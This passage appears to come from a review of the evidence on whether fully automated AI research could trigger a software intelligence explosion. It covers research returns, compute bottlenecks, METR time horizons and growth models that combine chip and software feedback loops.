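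Estimates based on prices are even higher. The price of reaching a given score has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. Developers can also use more computing power in training to make a model cheaper to run, for example by training a small model to imitate a large one. This is useful, but a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has to take the extra computing power from other uses.

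Measuring progress in training models rather than in running them can distort estimates of r. Forethought explains that if an improvement lets developers make a model half the size without loss of quality, each copy needs half as much compute to run, but training needs only a quarter as much, because the smaller model also needs half as much data. If all progress were of this kind, an r measured on training compute would be twice the r that determines how many AI researchers the chips can run. OpenAI measured both kinds of efficiency only in image recognition, where they improved at nearly the same rate, doubling every 16 months for training and every 15 for running. Nobody has made an equally direct comparison for the largest language models.

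Tadepalli finds that the rate of efficiency progress matters more than any other input to his model. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs together. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did.

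### Progress that depends on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that a better algorithm does not save the same proportion of computing power in every model. The calculations above all assume that it does, because they treat algorithmic progress as a single number. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the differences to the largest training runs. Between 2012 and 2023, the innovations they studied made training 6,930 times more efficient at the largest scale. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700. The remaining factor of 2.6, or about 9% a year, was independent of scale.

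Some of the apparent improvement in algorithms came from using them in bigger models. If developers had stopped buying chips in 2012, many of the later inventions would have saved them little computing power.

Taken at face value, the scale-independent part gives an r of 0.09/0.86, or about 0.10. Diminishing returns would then come close to imposing a cap. With 1,000 times the research effort, efficiency would only slightly more than double before growth fell back to its old rate. Tadepalli gives this estimate one-sixth of the weight in his average. Had he divided that weight between the other two training estimates, his central value of r would have been 1.24 instead of 1.07.

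Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two equations. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where T is the computing power used for training. In that case, better algorithms can always make up for a lack of chips. Their extreme alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100 and A is 50, so their product, capability, is 5,000. Doubling A raises capability to 10,000, but doubling it again adds nothing until the developer gets more chips. Automated researchers could therefore keep improving the algorithms and still reach a limit on capability.

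An r of 0.10 may be too pessimistic, for two reasons. First, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they expected to build large models. With a fixed stock of chips, developers would have looked for other improvements, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. Second, the figure includes only gains that are equally large at every scale. A developer whose stock of chips was fixed in 2026 would still have an enormous number of them, so a new method that helps only very large models would be useful to it. Gundlach and colleagues would class that method as dependent on scale, so the figure would exclude it.

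The right value for a software intelligence explosion therefore probably lies somewhere between 0.10 and the usual estimates near 1. To narrow this range, researchers would need to know how fast algorithms improve when the scale stays at its present level. They cannot learn this from the historical record because the scale kept growing.

### Shrinking gains on a benchmark

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that each improvement in AI costs more than the last, and that this contradicts the idea of an intelligence explosion. He cites scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to medicine. The best score rose by 16.1 percentage points in 2021 but by only 3.6 in 2025. Over roughly the same period, annual spending on AI research and development grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

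Scores cannot exceed 100%, so a smaller gain in points need not mean slower progress. If the 2021 gain started from a score of 44% and the 2025 gain from 88%, the first reduced the share of wrong answers from 56% to 39.9%, and the second from 12% to 8.4%. Both removed a little under a third of the remaining errors, so by that measure progress did not slow down. If some of the official answers are wrong, the highest meaningful score is below 100% and the last few points are even harder to get.

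A model that improves steadily will show the same pattern. If the odds of a correct answer rise 2.7-fold every year, a model that starts at 50% scores 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% in the following years. Its yearly gains shrink from 23 percentage points to 3 even though its rate of improvement is constant. Chess ratings have the same problem of units, but it is worse here because scores cannot exceed 100%.

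Indexes that combine many tests of different difficulty avoid much of this problem. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on one of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index, than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. This shows that capabilities kept improving when MMLU scores had little room left to rise. It does not establish that r is high, since extra computing power may also account for much of the newer model's lead.

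The spending figures do not support a low r either. Spending grew from $52 billion to $250 billion over five years, a rate of about 0.31 a year. If training efficiency tripled annually in the same period, r would be 1.10/0.31, or 3.5. That estimate is unreliable because the spending covers much more than research on algorithms, and a dollar buys more computing power every year. Developers have had to keep increasing their effort, as El Louadi says, but every estimate in this section, including those above 1, comes from a period when effort was growing rapidly.

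### Experiments and company data that could narrow the range

More accurate growth rates would only partly help, because Ho and Whitfill also doubt that Jones's equation holds for increases in effort as large as automation would bring. Some of the earlier estimates implied a λ above 1, which they find unrealistic. They hope that the ratio r is more reliable than the two exponents used to calculate it.

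One of the proposed controlled experiments would train models on old and new data, with the algorithms held fixed, to measure how much software progress comes from better data. If data explained most of the progress, the experiment's proposers would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely, since data may be harder to improve by thought alone. That conclusion would be uncertain, because AI systems can also filter data, write practice problems and build training environments.

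Another experiment would give teams of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each team improves an algorithm. Without random assignment, the best researchers tend to get the most chips, which makes it hard to separate the effects of talent and computing power. A third experiment would test whether methods that work in small models also work in large ones. If they usually do, automated researchers could learn a great deal from small experiments. But checking a result at the largest scale takes a training run that only a few companies can afford.

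Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions. Companies could use AI agents instead of people in the randomised experiment, or ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If managers said that doubling both would raise the rate of discovery by 50%, λ would be about 0.58. Their answers would be opinions rather than measurements, but managers who allocate staff and chips have more information than outside forecasters.

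AI companies could also narrow the range by publishing figures they already have:

- the computing power used to train each model since 2024, and the efficiency of their algorithms at several scales
- the number of researchers, separate from engineers and other employees
- spending on experiments, and on running AI systems that help with research
- total research spending over several years, with a price index that reflects falling chip prices and rising wages

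Outsiders have some information about how much AI companies spend on experiments. In 2024, for example, only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power went into final training runs. But outsiders know almost nothing about how much the companies spend on running AI systems as research assistants, and this gap has become more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. If such use made up 5% of research spending and grew at that pace, while everything else tripled annually, total effort would be growing 4.5-fold a year. If efficiency still tripled annually, the ratio would fall from 1 to 0.73. But because effort would be changing so abruptly, progress would no longer be on a steady path, and the ratio would not reliably measure r until efficiency had had time to respond.

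## Computing power and tasks that only people can do

A million AI researchers would achieve little if they had to share a handful of chips for their experiments. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of chips and the number of human staff stay fixed. The fixed staff matters as long as AI systems can't do some research tasks. How much a fixed input slows progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ.

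Suppose that research output depends equally on labour, L, and experimental compute, K, and that both start at 1. Economists usually combine such inputs with this formula:

output = (½ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1, the formula becomes √(K · L). The table shows output as labour grows and compute stays at 1.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Unlimited labour |
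|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

If σ is 2, researchers with plenty of time to think can make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments. A hundredfold increase in labour then raises output 30-fold, and more labour keeps adding to it. If σ is 0.5, researchers have little to do without experiments. The same increase in labour then almost doubles output, and no further increase could raise it beyond double. Output has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, but the ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1.

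Because evidence about AI research was lacking, Epoch AI relied on Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in US manufacturing was about 0.7. Epoch AI argued that a value that low would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson reconstructed the argument and calculated that such a σ would limit software progress to about six times today's pace, however many AI researchers were added. Other economic estimates of σ range from roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the limit anywhere from 2 to 100 times today's pace.

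### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They use Jones's equation, but with research effort made up of labour and experimental compute, as in the formula above. Once AI systems can stand in for human researchers, labour grows with A while experimental compute stays fixed. Whether growth then accelerates without end depends on σ:

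| σ | What a lasting acceleration requires |
|---|---|
| above 1 | r above 1 |
| exactly 1 | r times labour's share of research effort above 1 |
| below 1 | β below 0 |

With a labour share of one-third, for example, r would have to exceed 3 at σ = 1. A β below 0 would mean that discoveries get easier as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI. A σ below 1 therefore practically rules out an endless acceleration, but it doesn't determine how much progress comes before the acceleration ends.

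To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of people and chips. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company should then raise its computing power per researcher by σ%. Whitfill and Wu collected wages, headcounts, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

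They estimated σ using two different measures of the second input. With raw computing power, σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies that researchers could easily make up for a lack of chips. With the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest training runs, σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The formula does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

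The same data can give both answers. Suppose the price of computing power halves while wages stay the same, and a company triples its computing power per researcher. The relative price changed by a factor of two and the quantity by a factor of three, so σ is ln(3)/ln(2), or about 1.6. Now suppose the company's largest training run also uses six times as much computing power as before. The company can then run only half as many frontier-sized experiments per researcher, and each one costs three times as much. The price per experiment tripled and the number per researcher halved, so σ is ln(2)/ln(3), or about 0.6.

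Whitfill and Wu do not settle on either version. The one with raw computing power has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of the largest training runs to the regression should have left σ unchanged, and instead σ fell sharply. The gap between the versions persisted when they restricted the sample to DeepMind, where the wage data are best (2.30 against −0.01), or to the years from 2020 (1.49 against −0.77). A different calculation of compute prices lowered the estimate for raw computing power to 0.89, which is below 1, so this check is less reassuring than they suggest. The practical difference might be small, because with equal weights a σ of 0.89 still allows research output to rise about 300-fold.

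The weakest part of the data is experimental compute, which companies do not publish. Whitfill and Wu set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, because that was reportedly OpenAI's ratio in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. An error in the ratio would not distort σ if it were the same every year. But a constant ratio means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in their data, so they concede that their estimate for frontier experiments "could be badly wrong".

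### Whether experiments have to grow with the largest models

Suppose first that researchers can learn what they need from experiments on models of a fixed capability. When algorithms become twice as efficient, each experiment needs half the computing power, so the same chips can run twice as many. Labour and experiments then both grow in proportion to A, so neither becomes a bottleneck, and the condition for acceleration doesn't depend on σ. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, as it would if research needed no experiments.

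Now suppose researchers learn something from an experiment only if it uses, say, a thousandth of the computing power of the largest training run. Better algorithms make the experiment and the training run more productive by the same factor, so the chips still run the same number of useful experiments even as the AI workforce grows. If σ is also near zero, almost all the additional labour is wasted.

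The developer could move chips from running AI researchers to running experiments, but if each use had half the chips, this could at most double the number of experiments. Better extrapolation would help more, because researchers who learned to draw the same conclusion from experiments a tenth of the size could run ten times as many. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for this in their model but keep it constant, which amounts to assuming that AI researchers never get better at extrapolating than people are.

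Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers may learn little about what works in ever larger models from experiments that use little computing power. But they can already make some predictions from very small models, and further research could plausibly improve the method.

A few months before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, Davidson considered the possibility that only near-frontier experiments count, and argued against it. Over the previous ten years, he wrote, the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments had fallen. If those experiments were the constraint, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he thought it had not.

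This is good evidence against a σ of zero, because if σ were zero, even a fast-growing research staff could not have made up for fewer experiments. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because many of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues studied depended on models getting larger.

### Davidson's other reasons for optimism

Davidson also doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. The estimates mostly come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an AI workforce could grow by several orders of magnitude. They also measure short-run effects. Over longer periods σ is closer to 1, possibly because firms with many workers and few machines invent ways of working that suit that mix. A factory might need years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise their research within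 days or weeks.

Factory data also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would go six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. That speedup would not require more chips. He adds that AI can improve by several routes, including small experiments, better-designed experiments and better software around a finished model, and that developers would switch to whichever needed the fewest chips.

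His main reason, though, is that he thinks the ceilings are too low. After talking to AI researchers, he finds it implausible that unlimited labour would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and he has some doubts about any ceiling below 30. He concludes that σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. On that view, a shortage of chips would hardly matter early in a software intelligence explosion but could stop it later. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10–40%.

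The argument from ceilings depends on intuition about a situation nobody has observed. Forethought's note acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed. The argument also depends on the weights in the formula. Davidson gives labour and computing power equal weight and treats the choice as minor. With σ at 0.83, giving computing power the two-thirds weight used in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* lowers the ceiling from 32 to less than 8.

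The effect on the early stages is also larger than Davidson suggests. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour raises output about 32-fold if σ is 1 and about 10-fold if σ is 0.83. Self-sustaining acceleration would end even sooner, because growth keeps speeding up only while r times the percentage rise in output from each extra 1% of labour is above 1. At σ = 0.83, that percentage starts at 0.5, falls to 0.33 when labour has grown 32-fold, and reaches 0.2 at about a thousandfold. Even if r were 4, growth would stop speeding up once the workforce had grown about 240-fold. Davidson can avoid this result only if efficiency gains also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which again depends on how large useful experiments have to be.

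The history of AI research doesn't easily show how much progress depends on labour and how much on hardware, because the two grew together. The post *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* estimates that AI algorithms improve three- to fourfold a year, while labour grows about 1.6-fold after an allowance for crowding and hardware grows fourfold. If hardware has a weight of two-thirds, labour accounts for only about a seventh of the growth in research effort. If hardware's weight is much smaller, labour accounts for most of the same progress.

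Researchers may also run short of data. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers already get around this by training models on their own successful attempts at problems. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an AI agent can change a training program, run it and check whether the result improved. In biology, getting an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment, so a shortage of data could limit AI systems' knowledge of biology without slowing their work on algorithms.

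### The limit from tasks that AI cannot do

Tadepalli analyses the period before full automation, when AI systems can do only a share α of research tasks and people have to do the rest. He assumes that progress on one task cannot easily make up for a lack of progress on another, so σ, which here measures substitution between research tasks, is below 1. With a human staff of L, research output can then never exceed

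L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

even if AI labour is free and unlimited.

If σ is zero, every task is needed in a fixed proportion, as in the extreme case that Thorstad took from Aghion and colleagues. Automating half the tasks then at most doubles output, because the human staff can concentrate on the other half. If σ is higher, plentiful work on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce work on the rest, so the limit on output rises faster as more tasks are automated.

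| σ between tasks | Limit with half the tasks automated | Limit with nine-tenths automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times the human workforce | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.61 | 6 times | 370 times |
| 0.83 | 59 times | 760,000 times |

Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, a value from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy. He says no one has directly estimated σ between research tasks. Over the range he considers, from 0 to 0.83, the limit when nine-tenths of tasks are automated varies by a factor of more than 70,000.

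A laboratory's output could be well below its limit because AI labour is finite. Suppose σ is 0.61 and AI systems supply 100 times as much labour as the human staff. With half the tasks automated, output is 5.5 times what people could produce alone, close to the limit of 6. With nine-tenths automated, it is 68 times, and more AI labour would still help a great deal. The tasks that only people can do therefore hold research back severely at first, but much less as automation proceeds.

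### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's model therefore has two conditions for a software intelligence explosion. Every time cumulative research effort doubles, both the AI labour that the chips supply and the limit set by human-only tasks must more than double. He calls the first kind of progress "efficiency" and the second "capability".

If AI systems don't become capable enough, the AI workforce keeps growing, but research moves only as fast as people can do the remaining tasks. Efficiency also has to improve enough, because otherwise AI systems take over more tasks while sharing the same chips. Output can never exceed the combined labour of the human staff and the AI systems that the chips can run, so automation alone cannot keep research accelerating.

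He measures efficiency with the r of 1.07 from the previous section. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks or a record of which ones AI can do, so he uses time horizons instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which a given model has a 50% success rate. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

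Tadepalli converts a system's horizon into a share of tasks by assuming that the system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He then needs to know how research work divides between short and long tasks. Among METR's own tasks, the share of working hours in tasks longer than a given length falls by about 60% each time that length doubles. Each doubling of the horizon would therefore automate about 60% of the remaining human work.

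He puts four more numbers together with that one:

- the horizon grows at a continuous rate of 1.93 a year
- better software accounts for 46% of that growth, and more training compute for the rest
- research staff grows at 0.86 a year
- σ is 0.61, so 1 − σ is 0.39

The 60% corresponds to an exponent of 1.31, and so

capability return = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Each doubling of research effort cuts the share of tasks that only people can do by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the limit on output about 11-fold, more than the twofold rise needed. Even if σ were zero, the return would be about 1.35, still above the threshold.

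The exponent is the least certain of these numbers. It comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, none with a measured length above 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli fits it to all tasks longer than one hour, it drops to 0.52 and the capability return to about 1.4. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most research lacks. Deciding which of five research directions to pursue might take an experienced scientist ten minutes, yet it could be harder for AI systems than a day of programming. If many of the remaining human tasks are of this kind, a longer time horizon is weak evidence of how soon AI will take them over.

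### What the simulation shows

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew all six inputs to his calculation at random 200,000 times. Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough in 49% of the draws, only capability did in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the draws.

He warns that the 49% is the share of draws from ranges he chose to span the published evidence, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. That evidence is noisy and describes past AI development. The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is more robust, since it depends only on which of the two returns is lower. This finding also means that human-only tasks have fairly little effect in his model. Efficiency passed its threshold in 56% of draws, so adding the condition on capability ruled out an explosion in only another 7% of draws.

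Tadepalli's model uses chips only to run AI researchers. It leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which he names as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks he has omitted. If labour and experimental compute combine with σ = 1, and labour has a weight of one-third, his estimated efficiency return falls from 1.07 to 0.36. The top of its 95% interval falls from 2.52 to 0.84, which puts the whole interval below the threshold. Efficiency could still surge temporarily. If full automation multiplied research labour by 1,000, efficiency would rise about 46-fold before growth returned to its old rate.

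Two other omissions have the opposite effect. This model assumes that AI systems never take over the last human tasks, although some experts expect nearly full automation within a few years. It also treats an AI system with better judgement than any human researcher as only a more efficient way of doing the same task, so it leaves out an intelligence explosion driven by superhuman choices about what to study.

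### Weak links in the wider economy

The idea behind Tadepalli's limit comes from research on economic growth. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) builds on the economist William Baumol's "cost disease". Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors that improve slowly take up more of it. Growth then depends increasingly on work that is essential but hard to improve. In the paper's model, growth can still become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

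They took the pace of automation as given and assumed that machines do not get better at the tasks they already perform. Jones and Tonetti (2026) drop both assumptions in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model, new ideas improve the machines, better machines take over more tasks, and some of those tasks produce new ideas. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kind of work. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

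This feedback loop makes growth accelerate, but slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, incomes become infinite around 2060. Even then, the explosion arrives only when machines take over the last tasks that people do. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) also concludes that growth will not speed up much until AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that still depend on people. For example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

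Both dates depend on how fast automation has gone so far, which is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks companies had automated in each year, a measurement they themselves call "heroic". They also assume that automation will go no faster than it has in the computer industry. A blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), disputes that assumption. Its author thinks automation will come earlier than they allow for, so he expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario.

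Neither forecast applies directly to AI research. An economy's weakest links include physical work, such as building, nursing and farming, that AI may be slow to take over. AI research is mostly digital and often has clear measures of success, which is why Chan and colleagues think AI may automate it before most other work. Algorithms could therefore improve enormously inside a few companies years before the weak links in the rest of the economy were automated.

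## Whether more chips and investment could offset diminishing returns

The limits in the last section apply mainly when the number of chips and human staff stays fixed. AI developers are adding both quickly, and capable AI systems could help them add more. AI could design better chips and, with the help of robots, build and run the factories that make them. It could also earn revenue to pay for chips, data and staff.

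Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, estimate the returns to research effort, r, for chip design and chip production. For design, they start from an r of about 5, based on the past record of hardware research. They assume that thinking, the only input AI researchers would supply, makes up 60% of the total, which reduces r to 3. They double this to 6 because cheaper computing power lets developers train more capable models as well as run more copies. They then lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone, and somewhat further to account for experts who think chips are nearing physical limits.

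In chip production, if robots can do all the physical work, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so r equals 1. Any improvement in the robots raises r above 1. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, the three researchers put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% from software alone, 65% from chip design alone and 80% from chip production alone. With all three loops running, they put it at about 90%.

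The higher figure comes from adding up the r values of the loops. If software has an r of 0.7, chip design would need to add only 0.3 to bring the total to 1. But this assumes that AI has fully automated each kind of work, and the estimates could all be wrong for the same reason. For example, if extra computing power stopped making AI more capable, both chip loops would weaken.

### How loops that are too weak alone can combine

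Once the stock of chips can grow, Jones's equation needs a second equation beside it. Suppose that

dA/dt is proportional to A^0.8 · C^0.5

dC/dt is proportional to A^0.4 · C^0.4

where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is the stock of chips. The first equation describes fully automated software research with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7. The exponent on A is below 1, so with fixed chips the growth rate would fall. In the second, AI systems earn money that buys chips, and a 1% increase in AI labour (A · C) raises chip purchases by 0.4%. This loop is also too weak to accelerate by itself. The four exponents form a matrix:

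| | Effect of 1% more efficiency | Effect of 1% more chips |
|---|---|---|
| On the rate of efficiency gains | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| On the rate of adding chips | 0.4% | 0.4% |

If efficiency rises by 1% and the stock of chips by 0.58%, efficiency gains speed up by 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 1.09%, and chip purchases by 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.63%. Each of these increases is 1.09 times the rise in the corresponding stock, so both stocks grow at a higher percentage rate than before. Progress therefore accelerates, although neither loop alone would be enough to cause this.

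The factor of 1.09 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a mix of changes when it leaves the proportions of the mix unchanged. With any number of stocks, growth accelerates without outside help if

ρ(M) > 1

where M is the matrix of exponents and ρ(M) its largest eigenvalue. If chip purchases rose by only 0.2% for each 1% of extra AI labour, the largest eigenvalue would be 0.94. The two loops would still help each other, but growth would slow down.

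Cunningham and colleagues apply this condition to a larger system, in which AI capability raises economic output and output pays for data and several kinds of computing power. After some algebra, acceleration requires

h·a/β + y·(t + d) + a·y·(e + k)/β > 1

Apart from β, each letter is a percentage response to a 1% increase in something else:

- a, t and d are the responses of capability to algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data
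- h, e and k are the responses of the rate of discovery to capability, experimental compute and the computing power that runs AI researchers
- y is the response of output to capability

The first term is the software loop, and it equals r if capability rises one for one with efficiency. The second describes AI that earns money for larger training runs and more data, which improve AI without any new algorithms. In the third, the money pays for experiments and AI researchers, which do produce new algorithms. Take β = 0.5, a = 1, t = 1, d = 0.2, h = 0.3, e + k = 0.5 and y = 0.2:

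- software: 0.3 × 1 / 0.5 = 0.60
- training compute and data: 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24
- experiments and AI researchers: 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.20

The total is 1.04, just enough. If y were 0.1 instead of 0.2, it would be 0.82.

The value of y is one of the least certain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. That suggests a low y for the economy. But output can also mean the revenue of a single AI company, which has typically grown about threefold a year. A company can grow by taking business from other firms, so its y can be much higher than the economy's. Investors may also pay for chips long before the revenue arrives.

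### How much automation an explosion would take

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues extend the condition to the whole economy. Their model is a network of sectors. One sector produces goods, and three do research, on software, on computer hardware and on technology in general. AI systems do a share f of the tasks in each sector, and the supply of AI labour is

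AI labour = software efficiency × number of chips × calculations per chip

A better algorithm adds labour to both hardware and software research. Better hardware does the same, and also lets each dollar buy more computing power. Extra output pays for more chips and other equipment.

An earlier presentation of the model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, reduces the eigenvalue condition to a weighted sum:

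0.5·f(general research) + 1·f(goods) + 1·f(software research) + 5·f(hardware research) > 1

The weights for software and hardware are their r values. The weight for general research is the economy-wide r of 0.32 divided by labour's 60% share of income. With no AI in the model, the largest eigenvalue is only about 0.4 on the presentation's figures, as expected for an economy that has grown for a long time without exploding.

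If AI automated the same share of tasks everywhere, the weights would add up to 7.5 and the threshold would be 1/7.5, or 13%. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report the same 13% from the finished paper. They also estimate that automating a hardware research task has about ten times the effect of automating a task in goods production. The weights above imply five times, so the sum only approximates their final calibration, but it is still useful for testing other cases.

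| Tasks automated | r for software | r for hardware | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% in every sector | 1 | 5 | 1.0 |
| all software research, nothing else | 1 | 5 | 1.0 |
| a fifth of hardware research, nothing else | 1 | 5 | 1.0 |
| all software research, 5% elsewhere | 1 | 5 | 1.325 |
| all software research, 5% elsewhere | 0.7 | 5 | 1.025 |
| all software research, 5% elsewhere | 0.7 | 1 | 0.825 |

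The fourth row resembles the paper's headline simulation, in which output becomes infinite within six years. In the fifth row, r for software is 0.7, which is too low for a self-sustaining acceleration on fixed chips but can be enough when chips can grow. With so little automation elsewhere, however, r for hardware would have to stay above 4.5, nearly as high as in the best decades of Moore's law. Automating 10% of hardware research instead of 5% would roughly halve that requirement.

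It is doubtful that hardware research will keep yielding such returns. The estimate of 5 for r is based on data from 1971 to 2014, and it is high because transistor density could still double many times. As transistors approach the size of a few atoms, fewer doublings will remain, however many AI researchers look for them, and r will fall towards zero. Chips may still improve in other ways, such as through designs specialised for AI, but past gains in transistor density are a poor guide to how far those improvements can go.

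The model also assumes a constant λ in every research sector. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible for workforces as large as those automation would create. Adding a million chip designers, for example, would do little to shorten the wait for a factory to make a test chip.

The 13% threshold depends on another generous assumption, that σ between tasks is 1. If σ is lower, the tasks left to people hold back output and the loops weaken as they run. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode in that case if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, so the outcome would depend on how quickly automation advances, not just on whether it passes 13%.

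Even below the threshold for an explosion, the loops could make an economy grow much faster than it does now. In the model, only 8% automation is enough to double the long-run growth rate, because a loop turns part of every gain into a further gain. If that part is half, the total is twice the original gain, and if it is nine-tenths, the total is ten times the original.

### The pace of the slower loops

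The eigenvalue condition doesn't measure how soon an explosion would arrive. If every factory, power plant and research project took twice as long, the matrix would be the same, but the explosion would take twice as long to arrive. Even an accelerating process can be slow. World population's successive doublings from about 200 million to 6.4 billion took roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy just past the threshold might need many decades before growth became explosive.

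Software can improve as soon as somebody writes better code, but a chip factory takes several years to build, and a data centre needs land, a power supply and often a new connection to the grid. If software's r is below 1, these slower projects set the long-run pace. Once the surge from automation has passed, the push from additional chips has to balance the drag from harder discoveries:

λ × growth rate of chips = (β − λ) × growth rate of efficiency

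growth rate of efficiency = r/(1 − r) × growth rate of chips

With r = 0.7, each doubling of the chip stock eventually brings 2.3 doublings of efficiency.

| r for software | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of chips | Time for efficiency to double if chips double every 7 months | If chips double every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 7 months | 24 months |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 3 months | 10 months |
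| 0.9 | 9 | under 1 month | under 3 months |

The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If that pace continued, automated research with an r of 0.7 would make software improve more than twice as fast as it does today. If chips doubled only every two years, efficiency would eventually improve a little more slowly than it does now, doubling roughly every ten months instead of every seven or eight. For progress to accelerate rather than run at a higher constant rate, the growth of the chip stock would have to speed up.

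*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes progress depend even more on chips by assuming that experimental compute is the only input that matters to algorithmic research. AI researchers then add nothing, and each doubling of chips brings only r doublings of efficiency (0.7 in the example, instead of 2.3). If growth in computing power halves, so does growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can complete.

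They tested one part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. The time horizon rose with compute in close to the predicted pattern, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models. OpenAI projects that its computing power will grow more slowly from about 2028. On that projection, AI systems that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Both dates are extrapolated from a period when the horizon doubled every seven months. It has grown faster recently, so both may be too late. The length of the delay also depends on leaving out research done by AI, which is what would drive an intelligence explosion.

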